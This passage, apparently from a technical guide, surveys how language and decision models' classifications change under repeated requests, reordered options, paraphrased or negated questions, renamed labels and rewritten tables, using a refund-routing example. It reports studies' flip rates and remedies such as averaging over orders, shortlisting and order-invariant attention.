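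Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly. They ran four open-weight models 50 times per setting, changing only the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, and larger batches increased the variation. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With two options whose scores are z₁ and z₂:

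p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

A small shift d in the gap between the scores changes the probability p by roughly p(1 − p) × d. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.8, and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a small Qwen model in a common 16-bit format and found that batching typically shifted the gap by about 0.08. In a yes/no question, a shift of that size would raise a probability of 0.79 to the refund threshold of 0.80 and trigger the payment, but would raise 0.990 only to 0.991. About one shift in a thousand exceeded 0.375, which is enough to raise 0.79 to 0.85.

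Fu and colleagues suggest that one call may be enough to estimate how prone an answer is to flipping, because the probability shows whether the answer is in the sensitive range. A developer who can make only a few extra calls could mainly repeat messages with probabilities near 0.8. But the overall repeat flip rate has to come from a representative sample, because messages near 0.8 flip more often than the rest.

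### Errors that repeat

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. In the college mathematics test by Atil and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs for 89 of 100 questions, but that answer was right for only 34 of them and wrong for the other 55. GPT-4o was consistent on only 50 questions, yet its median accuracy was 69%, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who compared only their repeat flip rates would have chosen the less accurate model.

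Sending the identical request again also repeats whatever misled the model. If a model favours the first option in the list, it will do so every time, and its repeat flip rate can still be zero.

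## Changing the order of the options

The tester has to reorder the options to detect a preference for whichever comes first. TypeSafe acknowledges in its documentation for Jev that models tend to favour the first option, and advises developers to reorder the list and check that the answer stays the same (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026, *Consider, Then Choose*).

### Running the test

The tester sends each case with the options in the original order, in reverse, and in several other orders. Each label moves together with its definition, while the state and the question stay the same. The tester then compares the answers by content, not position. If the model picks "refund" when it is the first of four options and again when it is the last, its choice has not changed. As a control, the tester sends the same number of identical requests in the original order and subtracts their flip rate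 from that of the reordered requests to estimate how much reordering adds. Some software sorts the options before the model reads them, so the tester should check the final prompt, if possible, to confirm that the order changed.

There are 24 ways to order four options and about 3.6 million ways to order ten, so the tester usually has to choose a few. A common choice is the set of *rotations*, made by repeatedly moving the first option to the end until every option has been in every position once. With R for "refund", B for "send to billing", T for "send to technical support" and N for "no action", the rotations are RBTN, BTNR, TNRB and NRBT. However, "refund" comes before "send to billing" in three of the four. If the model tends to choose whichever of two close options comes first, these rotations favour "refund". If the original order had been BRTN, the rotations would have favoured "send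 to billing".

Random orders avoid this regularity, but they can put an option in the same position several times by chance. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) use a random *Latin square*, a set of K orders for K options in which every option holds every position once. The options need not follow each other in a fixed sequence.

Testing only two orders is not enough. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026) tested Laya, a small open decision model, on 951 questions. On questions with 12 options, comparing two random orders caught only 48% of the cases that flipped at least once across six orders, and comparing four caught 82%. Testing 24 orders instead of six raised the flip rate from 26.7% to 35.2%. A flip rate under reordering, like a repeat flip rate, therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of orders.

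### Position and letter

Researchers first studied the effect in language models answering exam questions. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka showed that reordering the options can change a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to a preference for certain option letters. Some bias remained even when they told the model to avoid it or to reason step by step.

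If the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D from top to bottom, moving "refund" from first place to third also changes its letter from A to C. If the classification then flips, the cause could be a *position bias*, a preference for a place in the list, or a *letter bias*, a preference for a letter wherever it appears. The tester can separate the two by moving an option without changing its letter, or changing its letter without moving it.

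In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the options given to two open language models and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Change | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| New letters, same positions | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| New positions, same letters | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary shuffle, which changes both | 11.9 | 20.0 |

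Both biases exist, but position matters more in these two models. The gap may be a little exaggerated, because moving the options without changing their letters produces a list in an order such as C, A, D, B, which could itself confuse a model.

Khan and Logesh L isolated the model's biases towards certain positions and names by giving every option the same definition, so that the content favoured none of them, and assigning the names to positions at random. With 12 options, Laya's average probability for a position ranged from 4% to 18%, whereas an unbiased model would give each 8.3%. Laya also gave some names higher probabilities than others. A developer can run the same test on a hosted model without access to its internals. The test measures only a general bias, which may not affect the model's answer when the evidence is clear.

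### Stable accuracy and unstable answers

Song and colleagues at Tencent ran the most extensive test of reordering in decision models. Their main set contains 1,200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark and 500 legal exam questions from LEXam, each with 4 to 32 options. They compared two versions of Jev, twelve open models built to imitate it, and six generative language models, most of which were set to a low level of reasoning. They gave every model each question with the options in the original order, in reverse, and in six random orders. They also gave every model each question eight times with the options in the original order.

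Jev's accuracy was about 50% in every presentation, and for both versions the best and worst orders were only about 1.5 percentage points apart. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss how much the order affects individual answers. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, a net gain of seven out of 1,700 questions, or 0.4 percentage points. Another 176 answers switched from one wrong option to another, so 409 answers changed in all, almost a quarter of the set.

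To follow the individual answers, Song and colleagues use *retention*, the share of initially correct cases that stay correct in every later presentation. If Cₜ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly in presentation t, retention after t presentations is:

Rₜ = |C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₜ| / |C₁|

The vertical bars stand for the number of questions in a set. Jev 1.13 answered 855 questions correctly with the options in their original order, but it answered 231 of those incorrectly in at least one other order. Its retention is therefore 624 / 855, or 73.0%. A question counts as lost after one wrong answer, even if the model answers it correctly in later orders.

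| | Jev 1.13 | Jev 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions failed in the original order | 845 | 840 |
| Questions failed in at least one of eight orders | 1,076 | 1,079 |
| Initial successes lost in eight identical requests | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| Initial successes lost in eight different orders | 27.0% | 27.8% |

Retention cannot rise as the tester adds presentations, so the tester needs to compare reordering with repeating identical requests. Jev lost about three times as many initial successes under reordering as under repetition. The excess flip rate, which also counts switches between wrong options, was 25.8 percentage points for Jev 1.13 and 25.9 for Jev 1.14. It ranged from 2.1 to 7.2 points for the six generative models.

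The imitations of Jev show most clearly that repeatable answers can still depend on the order of the options. They lost at most 1.3% of their initial successes when the request stayed the same, but between 23.2% and 64.2% when the order changed. The best of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, chose the same option in all eight identical requests for every question, so the repeat test alone would not have revealed a problem.

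Some of these differences could arise because each model starts with a different set of correct answers, and a model that gets only easy questions right is less likely to lose those answers when the options are reordered. Song and colleagues therefore also compared retention on the 487 questions that Jev and all the generative models answered correctly in the original order.

| Model | Retention on shared questions |
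|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 84.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.6% |

Four generative models kept clearly more of their correct answers than Jev when the options were reordered, so Jev's special format did not protect it. The generative models at the bottom of the table were unstable even when the order stayed the same. Qwen changed 46.3% of its choices across eight identical requests and 51.1% across eight orders, so most of its instability did not come from reordering.

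These questions are much harder than deciding whether a customer wants a refund, and difficulty affects stability. Among SuperGPQA questions with ten options, Jev lost 15.7% to 20.1% of its initial successes on easy questions and 50.0% to 53.4% on hard ones. On 300 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Jev was right about 86% of the time, the two versions lost 8.7% and 10.2% under reordering, compared with 1.1% and 2.7% under repetition.

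The figures are lower still for ordinary classification, at least with a single shuffle. Teng and colleagues shuffled the options once in five sets of decision tasks and found that 4.7% of Jev's answers changed, compared with 1.3% when they repeated the questions unchanged. The shuffle changed 4.0% of answers on one of the sets, which had 300 messages from bank customers and 20 possible intents. That is probably closer to what the developer of the refund system should expect, though testing eight orders would reveal more changed answers than testing one.

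### More options and more steps

Longer lists make the problem worse, but test results can exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models and compared average accuracy with *worst-case accuracy*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order tried. On a task that sorts requests by intent, the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 2.2% below its average with 4 options and 55.8% below with 151. However, they tried as many orders as there were options, so the model had 151 chances to make a mistake on each question with the longer list and only 4 with the shorter one.

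Song and colleagues also found that answers changed more often on LEXam questions with longer lists of options, but the long and short lists belonged to different questions. Huang and colleagues instead used the same messages throughout, extended the lists from 2 options to 20, and shuffled each list once. As the lists grew, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed after shuffling rose from 4.7% to 17.0% on the bank messages and from 5.3% to 18.7% on newsgroup posts, which the model had to sort by topic.

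When an agent makes several decisions in a row, each one is another chance for error. Liu and colleagues tested this on web tasks where the model had to choose what to do next on a page at least five times. For the most robust model, Mammoth 27B, the worst-case success rate fell from 88.8% of the average success rate at the first step to 53.8% at the fifth.

### How the order decides between close options

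Huang and colleagues propose an explanation for these patterns. They asked the model about each option separately, showing it the state, the question and one candidate answer, and asking whether that candidate was correct. From the probabilities of "yes" and "no" they computed a score for each option i:

sᵢ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The researchers then turned the scores into probabilities with softmax. Because the model never saw two options together, these probabilities could not depend on the order of the options. They served as a reference for the usual method, which shows the model the whole list.

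With 20 options, the three highest-scoring ones usually held nearly all the probability. In over 90% of flips, at least one of the conflicting answers was among those three. This alone is weak evidence, since a model's answer will usually be a high-scoring option whether it flips or not. In three of the four tests, both answers were among the top three in about 70% to 80% of flips, which is stronger evidence. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B on the bank messages, the share was only 43.1%.

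In the refund system, changing the order would then rarely turn a clear refund request into "send to technical support". It would mostly affect messages for which "refund" and "send to billing" are both plausible. Longer lists contain more options that are plausible for the same message. As the list grew from 2 options to 20, the share of questions for which Qwen's best separate probability was below 0.9 rose from 7% to 24%.

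Shuffling the options changed more than a third of Qwen's answers when its best separate probability was below 0.8, and 7% when it was at least 0.999. The model's ordinary probability, read from the full list, was a poor predictor of these changes. It averaged 93% for the top option even in the least certain group, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably accept most of those answers. Laya's confidence was a better predictor. Laya's answers changed on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third.

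Huang and colleagues themselves found a gap in the explanation. When they rearranged only the top three options and left the other 17 in place, 14.0% of Qwen's answers changed. When they rearranged only the other 17, which the model had practically ruled out, 15.3% changed. The two figures were also close for Gemma 4 12B, at 7.2% and 6.0%. So the order mostly affects which of a few strong options the model picks, but rearranging the weak options can change that choice too.

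### Remedies

A remedy for sensitivity to the order of the options should not make the model less accurate. Developers have to measure both sensitivity and accuracy, because one can change without the other. For example, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that a two-stage prompting method made a GPT model much less sensitive to order on a standard benchmark without significantly changing its accuracy.

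Liu and colleagues compared eight remedies on the same 1.7-billion-parameter decision model. The table shows the results for six of them, in percent, averaged over seven datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct in every order tried |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9 | 57.5 |
| Correct for an average position preference | 67.9 | 55.4 |
| Train on shuffled lists, two passes | 68.6 | 58.8 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7 | 65.2 |
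| Make a shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Encode each option without the question | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Keep the options from seeing each other | 67.9 | 67.9 |

The position correction estimates how much the model favours each place in the list and divides that preference out of every answer, but it made the results slightly worse. Liu and colleagues infer that the effect of order varies from one question to the next, rather than coming from a single bias such as a preference for the first option. This also means that a developer cannot find one position for "refund" that is safe for every question.

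**Training on shuffled lists** reduced flips only slightly more than training on fixed-order lists in the comparison above. Khan and Logesh L reduced Laya's flip rate from 25.8% to 7.2% by training it further on 2,818 examples with shuffled options, but training on the same examples in a fixed order reduced it to 11.4%. The 4.2-point difference is uncertain because the results overlapped when they repeated the training with other random seeds. The shuffled versions ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% and the fixed-order versions from 8.6% to 13.8%. A language model wrote the training and test messages and their labels, so results on real messages may differ.

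**Averaging over orders.** Here the software asks the same question in several orders and combines the answers. The usual version, *cyclic averaging*, takes all K rotations of the list and averages the logarithm of each option's probability:

p(i) ∝ exp[(log p₁(i) + … + log p_K(i)) / K]

The results then have to be rescaled to add up to one. In tests by Huang and colleagues, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of two open models' answers without averaging and 9.3% with it. Some answers still change because the rotations depend on the starting order. In the refund example, the 24 possible orders of the four options form six separate families of rotations, and cyclic averaging uses only one. Averaging over all 24 orders would remove the dependence completely, but using every possible order is infeasible for long lists. Even rotations are slow when there are many options. With 151 options, they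 increased the typical response time of Liu and colleagues' model from 41 milliseconds to almost 4.8 seconds.

Voting is a simpler way to combine the answers. Song and colleagues took the option that Jev chose most often across the eight orders, which raised its accuracy by about one percentage point over a single request. They could not show that this vote was more accurate than a vote over eight identical requests. For more than half of the legal questions on which Jev changed its choice, it gave no correct answer in any order, so voting could not produce one.

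A more cautious developer might let the software act only when the model gives the same answer in every order. Jev did so in all eight orders on 57.7% to 59.1% of the main set, but more than a third of those answers were wrong. On the MMLU-Pro questions, where Jev was more accurate overall, 8% to 9% of such answers were wrong. An answer that changes with the order is a good reason to send the case to a person, but a refund may still be wrong even if the answer never changes.

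**Scoring the options separately.** Asking about each option alone removes the order, but the model can no longer compare the options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that replacing one of Jev's Choice questions with a yes/no question for each option lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

Huang and colleagues try to keep the comparison between options with a method they call Runoff. It scores each option separately and keeps a shortlist of at least three that together hold at least 99% of the probability. It then applies cyclic averaging to the shortlist, always starting from the ranking by separate scores. The order in which the caller listed the options affects neither step. Runoff needs no training and works with hosted models. It reduced the share of answers that changed under a shuffle from 13.2% to zero for GPT-6 Luna and from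 5.3% to 0.9% for Jev. Jev's remaining changes occur because its answers to identical yes/no questions vary slightly, which can alter the shortlist. Average accuracy rose slightly for both models.

If runoff cuts 20 options to a shortlist of four, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 option entries, compared with 20² = 400 for cyclic averaging. With only four options to begin with, runoff reduces the reading very little. It is also weaker on questions that require reasoning, because the shortlist more often omits the correct answer. With one model, it was 3.6 points less accurate than cyclic averaging on MMLU-Pro.

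A developer who controls the model can give it an order-invariant architecture, so that the order of the options doesn't affect its answer. In a language model, *attention* lets each token use information from other tokens. *Tree attention* restricts this so that each option can use information from the state and the question but not from the other options. All options also start at the same position number, as if each came directly after the question. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way was as accurate as the ordinary one on average, took about as long on short requests, and never changed an answer when the options were reordered.

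Accuracy depends on the model processing each option together with the question. When Liu and colleagues processed each option without the question, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On questions such as "which of these is not …", it fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

Other tests support the approach. Khan and Logesh L retrained Laya with a similar layout that its developers had written but never used in a released model. Its flip rate fell to 0.5% at almost the same accuracy as ordinary retraining, though it still favored certain option names. Teng and colleagues' model, Prism-1, goes further and never combines information from several options when scoring them. It was 0.9 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained model when built on Gemma, and about level when built on Qwen. When an answer counted only if it was right both before and after a shuffle, Prism-1 led by 1.6 and 3.7 points respectively.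 It trailed by about four points on a benchmark that was not in its training data. Teng and colleagues caution that it suits decisions in which each option can be judged on its own, not lists with an option such as "none of the above".

**Sorting the options.** The simplest remedy is to put the options in alphabetical order before every request. The caller's order then cannot change the answer, but the model still has a position bias. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from A to Z and then from Z to A, 7.2% of the answers changed for one model and 8.5% for the other. Accuracy was equal in both orders, but the bias helped different cases in each.

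Sorting the options by score has the same weakness as simpler sorting rules. Huang and colleagues listed the shortlist once, with the highest-scoring option first, and got 67.3% accuracy, compared with 69.0% when they averaged over the rotations. They suspect that the model's position bias then always favoured the top option. *IJev* (2026) points out that some bias remains even after averaging, because a fixed starting order always selects the same family of rotations.

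Sorting still lets a developer reproduce a decision when a customer complains. But it also prevents a shuffle test from detecting the bias, because the software undoes every shuffle before the options reach the model, so the flip rate is zero. To test such a system, the developer has to change the sorting rule, for example by reversing it, and count how many refund decisions change.

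## Rewording the question and renaming the options

Besides reordering the options, developers change the wording of a prompt, for instance when they tidy it up or give an option a clearer name. Four kinds of wording change need separate tests, because a model can pass one test and fail another.

| Change | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question | "What should we do with this message?" becomes "What is the right response to this message?" | Same option, similar probability |
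| Reverse the polarity | "Is a refund due?" becomes "Is no refund due?" | One minus the old probability |
| Rename an option | "refund" becomes "A", with the same definition | Same definition, similar probability |
| Reformat the evidence | A list of charges becomes a table | Same option, similar probability |

### Paraphrases

Alhetelah and Ahmad put their 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, to five models that had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, they calculated the share of paraphrases that received the most common answer. The average was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and around 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent.

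Even with an average of 91%, between 15% and 45% of the questions received conflicting answers. With five paraphrases, that average means 0.45 answers per question differed from the most common one. The share of questions affected is 45% if none had more than one such answer, and 15% if the disagreements were as concentrated as possible, with three on each affected question.

A model that says yes to almost everything will also look consistent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

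κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time and no otherwise. Two unrelated answers would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so 90% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.44. Between original questions and their paraphrases, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three most consistent models and 0.31 for the other two. All five models are now old. Alhetelah and Ahmad set the temperature to zero but did not report repeating identical requests, so some of the disagreement may not be due to wording.

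In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, sort 4,000 short news articles into four categories. The models had to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and give the category, a phrase copied from the article and three shorter copied terms. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, and ran each of the four prompts three times.

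Seven of the eight models assigned 83% to 96% of articles the same category under the base prompt and a paraphrase. In some models, rewording the prompt affected the output format far more than the category. The table shows the percentage of answers with readable JSON for two of these models.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.6 | 94.7 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2 | 14.8 |
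| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9 | 27.8 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9 | 96.0 |

Random variation between runs cannot explain these drops, because with the base prompt Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of articles, and Llama did so for 89.8%. The paraphrases were not simply bad either, since the second worked for Qwen and the third for Llama. The repeated runs are less useful for judging changes in category, because that comparison appears to treat unreadable JSON as a changed category, whereas the paraphrase comparison accepts any answer with a recognisable category.

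In the refund system, the model could choose "refund" under both wordings, but the customer would not get paid under one of them because the software could not read the answer. A tester should count that as a flip of the action. Decision models avoid this problem. Developers who use text answers can restrict the output to valid JSON, which Maiti and Chowdhury deliberately did not do.

### Asking the opposite question

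A yes/no question and its exact negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Their probabilities should therefore add up to one:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.83 for "Is a refund due?", it should give "yes" 0.17 for "Is no refund due?". If it gives 0.24 instead, the second answer implies a refund probability of 0.76. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would pay the refund after the first question but not after the second. The tester has to use an exact negation. "Should we reject the claim?" is not one if the company can also ask for more information.

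Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found much larger departures. They tested four open decision models, VON and three versions of Laya, on seven yes/no tasks with "Is it false that" added to the questions. The answer to the negated question contradicted the original answer in 97% to 98% of cases. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8% for one version of Laya and from 73.8% to 26.3% for VON. An instruction to pay attention to the negation did not help.

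Azizi and colleagues report changed decisions and accuracy rather than the sums, but they note that Laya's probabilities hardly moved. A model that ignores the negation gives the same probability p twice, so the sum is 2p, or 1.66 in the refund example. Such a model still passes if it gives 0.5 to both questions, because the sum is then 1. The test is most informative when the model gives a probability near 0 or 1.

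These decision models have at most 421 million parameters, so the result may not apply to Jev or to large language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small ordinary language model, gave contradictory answers somewhat less often, in 80% of cases. *Beyond Calibration*, a study Azizi and colleagues cite, found that a decision model's answers to logically linked questions violate the rules of probability.

Testers can also reverse the polarity of a question with more than two options. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) borrowed the idea from surveys, where researchers use reversed questions to catch inattentive respondents. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 classified 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. The reversed question asked what the main contribution was *not*, and each option combined two of the three types. Choosing "New finding or New theory" therefore implied that the main contribution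 was a new method. Across this test and two that changed the options' order or letters, 5% to 25% of the classifications changed, with fewer changes in larger models. The reversed question's options were also longer and more complicated, so the negation may not have caused every change.

### Renaming "refund"

Suppose the developer renames "refund" to "approve" but keeps its definition, "The customer asks for money back". In another version, the developer renames the four labels A, B, C and D, keeping their definitions. The probabilities in this example are invented.

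| Label | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.83 | Pay |
| approve | 0.76 | Do not pay |
| A | 0.81 | Pay |

The model chooses the same option each time, but whether the payment is made depends on the option's name. If identical requests produce probabilities between 0.79 and 0.83, the difference between "refund" and "A" could be due to chance, but the 0.76 for "approve" is outside that range. The probability may be lower because "approve" suggests that the claim is valid, which the definition does not require, and the message contains no proof of a double charge. The tester should also check that sorting the options by name has not moved "approve" to a different place in the list.

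### Labels that contradict their definitions

On most requests, an option's label and its definition point to the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which one the model follows. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the two by swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" and leaving everything else unchanged. They used 1,200 questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the work of AI agents. Before the swap, for example, "no" might mean "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" might mean "A human should inspect this run". A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition after the swap, and so return the other label.

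The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose a different definition after the exchange.

| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9 | 19.5 | 32.5 |
| false/true | 49.7 | 47.8 | 31.9 |
| negative/positive | 48.3 | 23.4 | 4.2 |
| 0/1 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| A/B | 6.0 | 26.0 | 1.7 |

The neutral names serve as a control, because swapping the definitions of A and B creates no contradiction. When Sun and colleagues sent Jev 300 of the questions twice unchanged, at most 1.3% of its answers changed. Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as letters and digits on Jev and Laya. Neutral names were not always harmless on Open-Jev, which changed 26.0% of its choices with A/B and between 2.0% and 31.6% with different pairs of random strings. Open-Jev's figures in the table also include 600 questions with less specific definitions.

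A different threshold would not have fixed Laya's answers. With the usual definitions, a randomly picked "yes" case scored higher than a randomly picked "no" case 93.8% of the time. With the definitions exchanged, this fell to 23.2%, so the model usually scored the "no" case higher.

Few developers would define "yes" as "No human attention is warranted". A label is more likely to conflict with its definition because someone edited the definition and kept the label. Suppose the definition of "refund" becomes "The customer asks for money back within 30 days of the charge". A request made after 40 days still fits the label but no longer meets the definition. A model that follows the label would still choose "refund", and its reply wouldn't show that it had ignored the new rule.

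### How labels reach the model

Azizi and colleagues measured how much the labels and definitions each contribute by removing each in turn. Their main test used 833 texts from three tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage accuracy of VON and one version of Laya.

| What the request contains | Laya | VON |
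|---|---|---|
| Usual labels and definitions | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Usual labels only | 85.6 | 51.0 |
| Letters and definitions | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| Neither usual labels nor definitions | 56.9 | 51.0 |
| Definitions under the wrong labels | 13.6 | 85.1 |

Laya can use the definitions, since it reaches 79.7% when the options have definitions but are labeled with meaningless letters. But when the labels are meaningful, deleting every definition makes no measurable difference. VON, by contrast, uses only the definitions.

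The cause is one line of code in each program. Laya's software writes each option into the model's input as the label followed by the definition, while VON's writes only the definition and uses the label afterwards to name the answer. Azizi and colleagues changed that line in both programs without retraining either model. Laya scored 80.7% whatever the options were called once the labels were removed from its input. Adding the labels to VON's input reduced its accuracy under the wrong labels from 85.1% to 22.8%.

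A model cannot react to labels it never receives, but VON followed the wrong labels as soon as it received them. Ordinary language models did too. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, fell from 75.5% to 20.7% under the wrong labels, so the effect doesn't depend on the special output format of decision models.

Option names can lower a model's accuracy even when they describe the options correctly. Azizi and colleagues built PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets in which only the definitions contain the rule for choosing between "escalate" and "hold". Replacing those names with A and B raised Laya's accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9% to 90.9%. The meaningful names apparently biased Laya towards a fixed answer, since 63.4% of its answers matched the one it gave to an empty ticket, compared with 52.4% when the options were letters.

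An early version of PolicyBench defined one option as "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters A and B changed Laya's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, which looked like a letter bias. The difference almost disappeared when both options had specific definitions. The refund system's "no action" option could cause the same confusion if its definition is much vaguer than the others.

Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice with different labels and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities are identical, the labels probably do not reach the model. A model such as Jev gives varying answers to identical requests, so the tester needs to call it repeatedly with each set of labels.

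### When a neutral label lowers accuracy

Renaming the options as letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7% in the main test by Azizi and colleagues. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, which used 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, the same change lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, although the definitions stayed the same.

A drop like this shows that the model was getting useful information from the old labels, but not that those labels were safe. The developer should give several people the letters and definitions without the old labels and ask them to choose. If they struggle too, the definitions are incomplete, and the developer can add what is missing and retest the model.

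If people choose correctly and the model does not, the model relies too heavily on labels. In one question from Sun and colleagues, the options were possible results of a computer program. The option "0" was defined as "The exact integer result is 0", so its label added no information. Yet when they attached the label "0" to the definition for −17, Laya chose −17.

In that case, the developer may have to keep meaningful labels, but should not assume that the model applies the definitions. In the 30-day example, the model would score well on a test set full of recent charges even if it ignored the time limit. The developer also needs to include messages about older charges, where "refund" is the wrong answer. Renaming the option to "refund within 30 days" would remove the conflict, and ordinary code could check the date more reliably than the model could with either label.

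A system can also ask the question with both sets of labels and send disagreements to a person. On PolicyBench, this removed 19% of Laya's cases and raised its accuracy on the rest from 74.2% to 89.2%. Telling the model to ignore the labels raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. A confidence threshold would be a poor substitute because, when the labels contradicted the definitions in the main test, Laya's confidence was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

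### Rewriting tables

Evidence such as an account record can also reach the model as a bare row of numbers, a list of named values or a table. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested four decision models and three language models with 21 kinds of rewrite. The models classified 3,481 rows from ten datasets, checked 2,000 claims about tables and flagged unusual records among 5,059. Zhang and colleagues checked that they could recover the original table from each rewritten one, and they also repeated identical requests.

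The table gives the percentage of row classifications that changed.

| Change | Jev | Clef | Kev-27B | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical request) | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Reverse the options | 5.9 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 26.8 |
| Rename the options A, B, … | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 18.2 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
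| Rename the options with synonyms | 7.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Paraphrase the instructions | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.1 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Reverse the columns | 17.5 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| Write the row as JSON | 14.7 | 13.7 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Jev, Clef and Kev-27B largely kept the same classifications when the options were renamed or reordered, although Clef's software sorts the options, so their original order can't affect its answers. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the model behind OpenAI's Decisions API, always gave the same answer to identical requests, but reversing the order of the options changed 22.7% of its classifications. In each of the three tasks, 92% to 100% of these changes were to the option now listed first. Classifications with a high probability changed less often, but 14% of those with a probability of at least 0.8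 still changed.

Only the decision models received definitions of the options in this task, which may explain why Qwen and Llama look much more sensitive to names in the table. The gap nearly vanished in the claim-checking task, where the language models had definitions too. Renaming the options A and B there changed 3.2% of Qwen's verdicts and 4.2% of Llama's, compared with about 2% for Jev, Clef and Kev-27B. When the options were renamed with synonyms in that task, 43.7% of GPT-6 Luna's outputs were invalid.

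Jev's stability here is compatible with its 32.5% flip rate in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues gave the options neutral names or synonyms, while Sun and colleagues used names with the opposite meaning. Uninformative labels seem to disrupt Jev's classifications much less than misleading ones.

Every model was sensitive to changes in the table itself. Reversing the column order changed about 10 to 20 percentage points more classifications than repeating the request. Depending on the model, 32% to 43% of classifications changed under at least one of six table rewrites. Repeating the request would also have produced some of these changes, but it changed only 2% to 9% of the open models' classifications.

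The other questions in a request can also affect a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the decision models 16 rows at a time, with a separate question for each. Shuffling the questions changed 14.9% of Clef's answers, far above its repeat rate of 1.6%. For Jev, the figures were 4.8% and 4.7%, which fits TypeSafe's statement that Jev evaluates each question in isolation.

Most of the changes affected uncertain cases. Table rewrites changed only 0.9% to 3.1% of the answers in the quarter of rows where each decision model gave its highest probabilities. But in row classification and the search for unusual records, 17% to 23% of decisions were wrong and stayed the same under every table rewrite. The models gave these errors almost as much probability as their stable correct answers.

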